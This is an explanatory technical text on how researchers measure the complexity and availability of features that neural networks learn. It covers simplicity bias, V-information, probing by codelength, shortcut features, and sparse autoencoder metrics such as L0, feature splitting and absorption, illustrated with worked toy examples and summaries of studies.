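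### Large outputs and complicated outputs

A function can be sensitive because it is complicated or just because its outputs are large. Doubling every output doubles the effective degree but doesn't change the normalised version. To limit the effect of output size, Zhang and colleagues apply the unnormalised version to predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, try to separate the two causes with a definition based on derivatives. For a function of one variable, let Mk be the size of its k-th derivative (M0 is the size of the function itself), and let d be the order of the highest derivative. Then

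complexity = d × Md / (M0 + M1 + … + Md)

Doubling the function leaves this ratio unchanged. But the formula can give a curve a much lower complexity than a straight line. If "size" means the largest absolute value for x between 0 and 1, the line 3x has a complexity of 0.5. Adding a slight bend, 0.01x², reduces it to less than 0.01, because d is now 2 and the second derivative is tiny. The definition is more useful for the argument that Chang and colleagues build on it. When an input changes slightly, all the derivatives contribute to the change in output, so we can't tell from the total whether the function is steep or intricate.

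The derivatives of a large network are hard to obtain, so an alternative for images is to split each one into low frequencies (broad changes in brightness and colour) and high frequencies (fine detail), then blend two images in one band at a time and record how much the outputs change. A high ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity indicates a simpler function.

The measure was tested on CLIP models after their non-linear steps were smoothed, which should make the functions simpler. For one model, more smoothing raised the ratio steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, while a measure of total output change stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. For a larger model, the ratio rose overall but dipped once. The test assumes that smoothing makes the functions simpler, and there was no independent way to check this.

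Another way to ignore the size of the outputs is to consider only the predicted labels. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define class stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. If we count distance in flipped bits, A and B both have a stability of 1, while C has about 2.06. By this measure, a single bit and a parity are equally simple.

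Von Berg and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about noisy data, a classifier that fits n examples with only about n parameters must have low stability. High stability requires about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, wider networks had higher stability and higher test accuracy. If we take stability as a measure of simplicity, larger networks can learn simpler functions.

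### The choice of inputs

The main weakness of these measures is that the result depends on which inputs we sample. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the average sensitivity of C rises from 0.5 to about 2.9. A stays at 1 and B at 3, so C goes from the simplest feature to nearly the most complex, although its rule hasn't changed. The degree and the DNF length don't depend on these probabilities because they cover every possible input. That doesn't help much with images, since almost every possible image looks like noise.

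Zhang and colleagues tested this dependence by drawing the paths between images of random pixels instead of photographs. The effective degree became only a slightly worse predictor of the generalisation gap for ResNet18, but it no longer helped as a training penalty. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 87.3% with the penalty on random-pixel paths, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training and 90.8% with the penalty on paths between real photographs. Apparently, a network can be simple between random images without being simple near the photographs it has to classify.

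Even on a path between two real photographs, most points are overlays of the two images, which a camera would not normally produce. Words can't be blended meaningfully, so the researchers blend the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent them. The measure then depends on the network's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function can get different values.

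Sensitivity also depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the first section's alternative encoding, where B is a single bit, B has an average sensitivity of 1 and the old x2 has an average sensitivity of 3.

### Tasks where a bias towards simplicity doesn't help

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this bias does harm. They measured complexity by total variation, which adds up the rises and falls of the output along paths between training examples. An output that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again has a total variation of 3. A single rise from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1 whether it is gradual or sudden, although the sudden rise has a much higher effective degree.

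To vary the bias, they let an algorithm design the network's non-linear step. The algorithm repeatedly trained new networks with a candidate step and adjusted the step to improve predictions on held-out examples. This barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that is already widely used.

The result changed when the same images were used for a regression task, in which the network had to output the category as a number, such as 7 for an image of a 7. The newly designed steps now clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The researchers also tested 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. Standard networks often did worse than decision trees on these datasets, and the new steps closed the gap.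 The best level of complexity still differed between datasets.

For image classifiers, the best level of simplicity bias can also depend on the test. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP models with a stronger bias did better on photographs unlike their training data, while models with a weaker bias were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes an attacker makes to an image to fool that particular model.

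Simplicity can also favour the wrong feature. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial pattern that will fail elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report such a failure for their own penalty. They joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. With or without the penalty, networks relied almost entirely on the digits. Accuracy fell from over 99% to about 48% when the researchers randomised the digits, but didn't change when they randomised the photographs.

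Complexity doesn't explain all of the improvements that Teney and colleagues found. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and those with the newly designed activation functions had different accuracies at the same total variation. The new activation functions must therefore have changed something about the learned functions that total variation doesn't capture.

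## How easily a network can decode or learn a feature

Sensitivity and degree depend only on which output goes with which input. But a feature that is hard to compute from pixels may be easy to read from a later layer of a network, and one network may quickly learn a feature that another may fail to learn. To predict which features a network will use, researchers also measure how hard a feature is for a particular decoder to extract or for a particular network to learn.

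### V-information

The mutual information between an input and a feature is the average number of bits that the input reveals about the feature. If the input determines the feature, this equals the feature's entropy, which is 1 bit for A, 1 bit for B and 0.34 bits for C. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the rule is to apply. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an encrypted image. Encryption is reversible, so the encrypted file contains the same amount of information about every feature of the image as the original does, but in practice nobody without the key can extract it.

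V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only the information that a decoder from a chosen family V can use:

V-information = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Here H_V(z) is the smallest average number of bits per value needed to encode the feature z using a decoder in V without the input x, and H_V(z | x) is the smallest average when the decoder is given x. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

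Let V be the family of linear decoders, which multiply each bit by a weight, add up the results and an offset, and convert the total to a probability. For A, a large weight on x1 brings the remaining uncertainty as close to zero as we like. For C, suppose x5 to x8 each have a weight of 20 and the offset is −70. The total is then 10 when all four bits are 1 and at most −10 otherwise, so the decoder always gives the right answer a probability close to 100%. For B, the best linear decoder gives a probability of 50% on every string, because each bit on its own is unrelated to the parity.

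| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| Linear V-information from the raw bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Linear V-information after replacing x2 with the parity of x2, x3 and x4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |

The entropy of C is only 0.34 bits, and a linear decoder recovers all of it. As a share of entropy, the decoder recovers 100% of A and C and 0% of B. C had the highest degree of the three features, but it is as easy as A for this decoder.

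The result depends on the exact family of decoders. Ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a probability, explains only about 27% of the variance of C, although it uses the same weighted sum of the bits.

The last row of the table shows that a reversible change to the input can raise V-information, though it can't raise mutual information. The layers of a network can also raise V-information. In the small network for B from the section on norms, a linear decoder can't read B from the input bits but can read it perfectly from the three hidden units.

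### Complexity across layers

Fel and colleagues use this effect to measure a feature's complexity. They run a network up to each layer, measure the linear V-information between that layer's activations and the feature, and average the results:

complexity = 1 − (1/n) × (sum of the linear V-information over n layers)

Suppose a network has three layers, and the V-information about a colour feature is 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The average is 0.95, so the complexity is 0.05. If the values for a whisker feature are 0, 0.2 and 1, the average is 0.4 and the complexity is 0.6. (A sentence in the paper describes high scores as a sign of easy access, but the formula and the reported results treat them as a sign of complexity.)

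The score depends on the network. If we add seven layers to the example that each preserve the whisker feature perfectly, the feature's complexity falls from 0.6 to 0.18, even though the network computes it in the same way. The score also depends on the scale. If we measure V-information in bits, C has a complexity of at least 0.66 even in a network where it can be decoded perfectly from every layer.

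The formula also relies on the assumption that each layer makes the feature as easy to decode linearly as it can. If a layer computes something useful that doesn't make the feature easier to decode linearly, the measure overestimates the feature's complexity. For example, a layer might compute the parity of x2 and x3 as a step towards B. Combining that parity with x4 is then the only step left, but the linear V-information about B is still exactly 0. Fel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a trained network, because the last layer of a classifier needs linearly separable categories, but they acknowledge that it clearly fails early in training.

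### Ten thousand features of an image classifier

Fel and colleagues applied the measure to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They built a dictionary of 10,000 directions in the layer just before the output, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each feature was the strength of one direction, and they calculated its complexity from 20,000 images.

The researchers sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of these to see what the features represented. The simple clusters responded to colours such as those of grass and sky, to lines, to blurred backgrounds and to watermarks. Clusters of medium complexity included ones for trademarks and parts of people, even though ImageNet has no category for people in general. The most complex clusters responded to structured shapes such as ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

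ResNet50 has residual connections, which let information skip a block of layers by adding the block's input to its output. After the third block, these connections already carried nearly all the information for the 100 simplest features. The network built up the 100 most complex features gradually, using both the blocks and the residual connections.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read each final feature from the network at each of the 90 training epochs, averaged the results, and subtracted the average from 1. This "time to decode" had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with complexity, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing. The correlation may overstate the relationship, because a feature that linear probes read badly everywhere gets a high score on both measures.

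Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to a category's score. Simple features were no more important than complex ones after one pass through the data, but they were clearly more important by the end of training. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while the complexity of the most important 1% fell. Fel and colleagues interpret this fall as a kind of sedimentation, in which the network moves its important features to earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of features at each stage, so simpler features may instead have replaced complex ones in the top 1%. They also studied only one network, to keep differences in architecture out of the analysis.

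### Probing by codelength

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers usually report its accuracy, but high accuracy is hard to interpret if the probe is powerful, because the network may have already computed the property or the probe may have done most of the computation. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2025, when researchers showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to whatever causal model they are looking for.

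A linear probe can fail to find information that the network contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov propose measuring the codelength of the labels given the activations, instead of accuracy alone. A prequential code adds up the probe's losses on labels it hasn't yet trained on, so the codelength is short only if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

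Suppose probes on two layers learn to predict a yes/no property from 1,000 evenly split labels, and both end up with 95% accuracy. The probe on layer 10 reaches this accuracy after 100 labels, while the one on layer 2 needs 800. Each label takes 1 bit to encode before that point and about 0.29 bits afterwards, so the codelength is about 360 bits for layer 10 and 860 bits for layer 2. The property is therefore much easier to extract from layer 10.

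Codelength also helps to detect memorisation. Suppose each of 5,000 words has a random yes/no label. A large probe can memorise the list and then label the same words in new sentences with high accuracy. But the labels follow no pattern, so the codelength must include about 5,000 bits for the list. If the network represents a property such as whether a noun is plural, that property follows regular patterns in the activations and should take far fewer bits.

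V-information describes the best decoder in the family, regardless of how hard it is to find. Codelength also reflects that difficulty. With unlimited data, the difficulty adds a negligible amount per label and the codelength per label approaches H_V(z | x), so the difference between the measures matters most for small datasets. Both measures still depend on the choice of probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible, using codelength to weigh accuracy against complexity, and comparing the results with those from probes trained on random representations.

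A probe that can decode a feature from a trained network doesn't show that the network learned the feature, because random layers already preserve a lot of information about the input. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that the higher layers of untrained networks already partly represent many input features. Training on a task then made the features relevant to that task easier to decode.

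### Predictivity and availability

Probes measure what someone can extract from a network. The network itself may use something else, especially when several features predict the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues explain these choices by the features' predictivity and availability. Paren writes predictivity as

predictivity = share of examples on which the sign of the feature matches the label

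with labels of +1 and −1. Suppose we keep only the 128 strings on which A and B agree and use their shared value as the label. Both features then have a predictivity of 1. If a network learns to use only A, it makes no mistakes on these strings. If B was the intended rule, the same network is wrong on all 128 of the other strings.

Predictivity can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For label C, the rule "always answer 0" has a predictivity of 94%, although its output carries no information about the input.

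Availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature, has no agreed formula. This can lead people to call a feature available, or simple, because networks learn it first, which makes the claim that networks learn simple features first circular. Using "simple" to mean "likely", which Carlsmith criticises, is circular in the same way.

To avoid the circularity, Hermann and Lampinen suggest calling a feature simple if a linear probe can decode it from an untrained network. Marty and colleagues instead use learning curves from separate networks, each trained on data with only one informative feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines availability by how closely a feature aligns with the neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs using the parameter gradients described in the section on effective parameters. This definition avoids the circularity if the kernel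 is computed from the initial weights, but a feature may align with the trained network's kernel because the network has already learned it.

The complexity score of Fel and colleagues is only partly independent in this sense. It measures where in the layers a feature appears, not when it appears in training, so the correlation between the two is an empirical finding. But both measurements come from the same trained network, so the score can't predict what a new network will learn unless the result carries over to that network.

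### Digits joined to photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) studies what happens when a simple feature and a complex one are equally predictive. It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that separates the two labels as well as the feature allows. A and C each need one piece, while B needs three, one between each pair of neighbouring totals of its three bits.

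Shah and colleagues built some artificial datasets in which a single threshold on one input separated the labels. The other inputs were just as predictive but needed several thresholds, because their values fell into bands that alternated between the labels. The networks ranked examples no better than chance when Shah and colleagues randomised the simplest input, but still ranked them perfectly when all the other inputs were randomised instead.

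The same pattern appeared with images that joined a digit to a photograph, where zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. In four standard image classifiers, randomising the digits scrambled the outputs, while randomising the photographs had no visible effect. Zhang and colleagues later used the same kind of image to test their simplicity penalty.

One explanation is that the photographs stop affecting training once the network can predict the labels from the digits. For a network with two labels, an example's pull on the difference between the scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If a few training images have the wrong digit, a network that relies on digits gives their correct labels a probability of about 0.01. Each of these images then pulls about 99 times as hard as an ordinary example with p = 0.99, and only the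 photograph indicates its correct label.

Experiments in which the digits predict the label imperfectly fit this explanation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports training networks on joined images whose digits matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. The outputs often still followed the digits, but the networks had learned the other half of the image well enough that retraining only the last layer gave almost optimal accuracy. When the digits always matched the label, retraining still worked if the other half showed different digits or clothing, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks.

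*Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that when the digits are imperfect, the easier the misleading feature is, the more slowly networks learn the intended one. The networks also keep the misleading feature in their activations after they have learned the intended one. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), when the digits matched 95% of the time, networks trained with Adam learned more about the photographs than networks trained with SGD.

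*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returns to the case where each half of the image perfectly predicts the label. Yunis trained a four-layer network, then swapped the digits in the test images while keeping the photographs and labels the same. The error rose to nearly 100%, whereas swapping the photographs instead had no effect on the error. This confirms the original finding for another architecture.

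Yunis then trained the same kind of network in rounds. After each round, he found the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix and blocked later networks from using them. The early networks used the digits, but as he blocked more directions, the networks relied increasingly on the photographs, until swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of the images. So this architecture can learn to use the photographs, but doesn't while the digits are easily available.

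Yunis also tested whether the networks represented the photographs without using them. A linear probe on the middle layers could tell cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 percentage points) for five from late rounds, compared with 50% by chance. He warns that these figures are probably too high, because the probe had nearly as much capacity as the original network. Untrained networks also carry partial information about many features, so 65.1% doesn't show that the early networks had learned to recognise cars. The only evidence that networks represent the photographs when the digits are perfect is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that they do so when the digits are slightly unreliable.

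### Parities with adjustable difficulty

Photographs and digits differ in many ways, and the difficulty of recognizing a car can't be adjusted in small steps. Paren instead uses parities, whose predictivity and availability he can set separately. Each feature has its own string of d bits and is the parity of about half of them, and the network has to learn which ones. To lower the predictivity to α, he flips the result with probability 1 − α. He treats a larger d as lower availability.

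Parities are hard to learn because knowing only part of the rule does not help predict the label. For d = 20, there are 184,756 possible choices of 10 bits, and knowing nine of the right ones gives no advantage. Specifying the correct choice takes only about 17.5 bits, less than 10 bits more than for d = 10. A feature can therefore have a short description and still be very hard for a network to find by gradual improvement.

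Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. The transformers were more robust to noisy labels but had trouble learning long parities, even when these predicted the label perfectly and there was plenty of data. MLPs overfitted the noise more, but their performance on long parities improved steadily with more data. This suggests that if a dataset contains a short, unreliable parity and a long, reliable one, a transformer is more likely to learn the short one.

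The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. Only the transformer was trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both techniques discourage a network from memorising noise, so they may account for some of the transformer's advantage on noisy labels. Paren chose the sizes so that both models would succeed on some parities and fail on others, and argues that no single way of matching the two models would be fair.

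More data sometimes made the transformers worse. In one comparison, Paren got worse results after doubling the width setting and the number of training steps and increasing the training set from 8,000 to 240,000 examples. With 256 examples per step, the smaller model saw each example about 320 times and the larger one about 21 times. Accuracy on the training examples was also low with the larger datasets, so the transformers were learning too slowly rather than overfitting. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformers could learn longer parities than before, but more data still slowed learning for parities they had only partly learned.

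A feature's availability therefore depends on the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training. The number of bits gives a clear order of difficulty within Paren's experiments, but it isn't enough to predict whether a particular network will learn a parity of a given length. It also doesn't apply to other kinds of features. For example, a linear decoder can compute C but not B, although C depends on more bits.

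### Equally accurate, unequally represented

Even when a network has learned two features equally well, one may account for much more of the variance in its activations than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measure each feature's share of the variance with a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value.

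Suppose a layer has two activations, 3a and b, where a and b are independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations have variances of 9 and 1, so a explains 90% of the total variance and b explains 10%. But a linear decoder can read both features without error, and each has a V-information of 1 bit. Rescaling can also change these shares without changing the network's outputs. If we multiply the activation for b by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, b explains 92% of the variance.

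Lampinen and colleagues found that ordinary training favours an easy feature over a hard one, even though nothing forces it to. They trained a four-layer MLP to compute two features of 32-bit strings, each with its own output. The easy feature was a single bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. By the end of training, the network computed both perfectly on new strings, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, averaged over 10 runs.

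The difference arose only partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the difference narrowed but remained. The easy feature's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and it grew especially fast while performance on the hard feature was improving.

They then tested whether the network was representing parts of the hard feature instead of the final answer, by measuring how much variance all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant bits explained together. The easy feature still explained much more variance when the network learned both features at the same time, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first. They conclude that hard features explain less variance partly because networks learn them later and partly because there are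 more ways to represent them.

Features present in only 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them.

These biases can make easy features look more important than they are. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions with the most variance, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had almost no effect on the plot. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computed just one bit, although it also computed the parity without error.

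Fel and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their study of ResNet50 by measuring each feature's importance by its contribution to the category scores, not by its variance. But they fitted their dictionary to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible. Leaving out a feature with little variance barely increases the reconstruction error, so the 10,000 features may leave out some hard ones that the classifier relies on.

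## Sparsity of activations

A list of activations is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to zero. Researchers treat sparsity as a kind of simplicity because a person needs to look at only the few active features to understand how a network represents an input. Sparsity of weights is a different property, which affects how large an explanation of the network has to be.

### Four ways to measure sparsity

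Take a list of N numbers, c1 to cN, ignoring their signs. Four common measures are

L0 = number of non-zero entries

L1 = c1 + c2 + … + cN

Hoyer measure = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1), where L2 = √(c1² + … + cN²)

Gini index = 1 − 2 · Σ (c(k)/L1) · (N − k + ½)/N, where c(1) is the smallest entry and c(N) the largest

A sparser list has a lower L0 or L1 but a higher Hoyer measure or Gini index. Both the Hoyer measure and the Gini index are 0 when all entries are equal. With a single non-zero entry out of N, the Hoyer measure is 1 and the Gini index is 1 − 1/N. Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth.

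| Measure | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Sparser list |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 | first |
| L1 | 2 | 10.3 | first |
| Hoyer | 0.59 | 0.97 | second |
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.72 | second |

L0 counts an entry of 0.1 the same as an entry of 10, whereas the Hoyer measure and the Gini index reflect that one entry holds almost the whole total. The L1 ranking depends on the units. If we divide the second list by 10, its L1 falls to 1.03 and it ranks as the sparser of the two.

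*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposes six criteria for a good measure of sparsity and tests fifteen measures against them. Four of the criteria come from the study of wealth.

| Criterion | What should happen to sparsity | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Falls when a larger entry gives some of its value to a smaller one | no | no | yes | yes |
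| Scaling | Stays the same when we multiply every entry by the same number | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Falls when we add the same amount to every entry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Stays the same when we join the list to a copy of itself | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | Rises when one entry, already large enough, grows further | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | Rises when we add a zero to the list | yes | no | yes | yes |

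Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure fails Cloning. For example, joining (1, 1, 0, 0) to a copy of itself lowers the measure from 0.59 to 0.45. Hurley and Rickard accept that Cloning is debatable, and the criterion doesn't matter when every list has the same length. Their version of L0 counts the zeros, while interpretability researchers count the non-zero entries. The non-zero count also fails Babies, because adding a zero leaves it unchanged.

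L0 does badly by these criteria, which reward lists where a few entries hold most of the total. But L0 counts the active features, and that count matters more to someone who has to look up what each one means.

### Rare features and sparse inputs

"Sparse" can mean that a feature is active on few inputs, or that an input activates few features. Suppose there are four features and four inputs. If each input activates a different feature, every feature is active on a quarter of the inputs and every input has an L0 of 1. If one input activates all four features and the others activate none, every feature is still active on a quarter of the inputs, but that input has an L0 of 4.

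The average L0 equals the sum of the features' activation rates. With 25,000 features and an average L0 of 65, the average feature is active on 0.26% of inputs. This fixes only the average rate, so some features may still be active on almost every input.

The activation rate measures how rare a feature is, which can differ from how complicated its rule is. Of our three features, A and B are each 1 on half of the strings, and C is 1 on a sixteenth. A and B therefore have the same activation rate, although one is a single bit and the other is a parity of three bits. C is the sparsest of the three, but its negation, which follows essentially the same rule, is active on 15/16 of the strings and would be the least sparse.

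### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers think networks store more features than they have units by giving features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. For example, when a language model reads "Canada", its activations may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Under superposition, a single unit takes part in many features, which makes it hard to interpret.

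A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that someone trains on the activations of another network, and it has many more hidden units, called latents, than there are activations. For a list of activations x, it computes

latents: h = relu(W1·x + b1)

reconstruction: x̂ = W2·h + b2

Each column of W2 is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The standard training loss is

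loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, and a larger λ makes the latents sparser. Training can't reduce L0 directly, because L0 doesn't change when a non-zero latent changes slightly, so its derivative there is zero. Training also has to keep the lengths of the columns of W2 fixed. Otherwise the network could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the latents sparser.

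The L1 penalty weakens latents that should be active as well as removing those that should not be. For example, if a single latent should have the value 3, the loss is (3 − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is 2.5.

Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

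Wide dictionaries can also contain many dead latents, which are never active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that up to 90% of latents in large dictionaries can be dead, and that a combination of training techniques reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. The number of latents in a dictionary therefore does not reliably indicate how many features it has found.

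### L0 as a stand-in for interpretability

Human judgements of interpretability are slow to collect and have no gradient, so training can't optimise them. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes sparsity as the usual substitute. If 50 latents are active and each has a clear meaning, a person can read 50 descriptions and add up the latents' effects. L0 counts the active latents but doesn't measure whether their meanings are clear.

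Sparsity doesn't always single out one description. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 1) equal 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1), but they also equal 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). Both descriptions have an L0 of 2. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in general and adds that the problem is worse when the dictionary must also be learned.

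To compare SAEs, researchers usually train several versions with different values of L0 and plot L0 against the reconstruction error. One design looks better than another if it has a lower error at the same L0. Some plots replace the error with the effect on the language model. If H is the model's loss with its original activations, H* its loss with the SAE's reconstructions and H0 its loss with the activations set to zero, then

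loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H − H0)

For example, if H is 3, H* is 3.3 and H0 is 9, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. The choice of vertical axis affects how much a higher L0 appears to help. When He and colleagues compared SAEs with L0 values of 80 and 160 on a small Qwen3 language model, the higher L0 barely changed the share of activation variance the SAEs explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions.

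An SAE can look good on these plots but explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible list of activations its own latent. It would then have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a wider or sparser dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L", but no single latent covered both.

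To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the one latent that best predicts the first letter, then add the next best latent. They score classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. If the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the feature as split. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

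A split like this may do no harm, because both latents are easy to understand. But a split can also improve sparsity without adding anything useful. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with a model that we can apply to features A and B. Suppose a network stores A and B along two separate directions. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 1, since each is active half the time. Another SAE could have latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Each is active on a quarter of the strings, so the average L0 falls to 0.75 with equally good reconstruction. The second dictionary therefore has the better L0, although its "both" latent only repeats what the other two directions already provide.

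### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in another Gemma SAE that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead.

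The specific latent had absorbed part of the general feature. Its direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the specific latent was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

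A toy model shows why sparsity causes feature absorption. One feature is active on 25% of inputs, and a more specific feature is active on 5%, always together with the first. With one latent per feature, the pair contributes 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average L0. If the specific latent's direction instead includes both features, the general latent can be inactive whenever the specific one is active, which reduces the contribution to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and still gives perfect reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data of this kind, it learned the absorbed version, but it recovered the features correctly when they were independent.

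Someone using the "starts with S" latent to find all such words would miss "short" without warning. A latent for deceptive behaviour could miss cases in the same way. This problem is easy to miss in measures averaged over many latents. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, warn that a reconstruction score can be 0.99 even when 5% of the latents behave wrongly, if the others compensate.

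The absorption rate is the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. The rate rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. It also covers only first-letter spelling, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses first letters to measure both splitting and absorption, so we know much less about how often absorption affects other concepts.

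### Mixing correlated features

An SAE can also combine features that tend to occur together. Suppose it has only one latent to represent a general feature and a specific one, whose directions are at right angles. The general feature is active on every input and the specific one on half of them, each with strength 1. If the latent points along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.50. If it points along the sum of the two features, the error is 0.25. The error is lowest, at 0.19, for a direction between these two, which matches neither feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds the same kind of minimum and attributes it to the reconstruction error, which is lower when a latent represents several features badly than when it represents one well.

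*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE can mix correlated features even when it has enough latents, if its L0 is too low. The experiment used artificial activations made from five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started with the correct directions but could use only 1.8 latents on average, and training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component instead. For example, if features for French poetry and Harry Potter are negatively correlated, the French poetry latent might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

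In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE that contained the true features but was also limited to 5 at a time. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the one with the true features had 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better than the correct one on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so better starting weights don't solve the problem.

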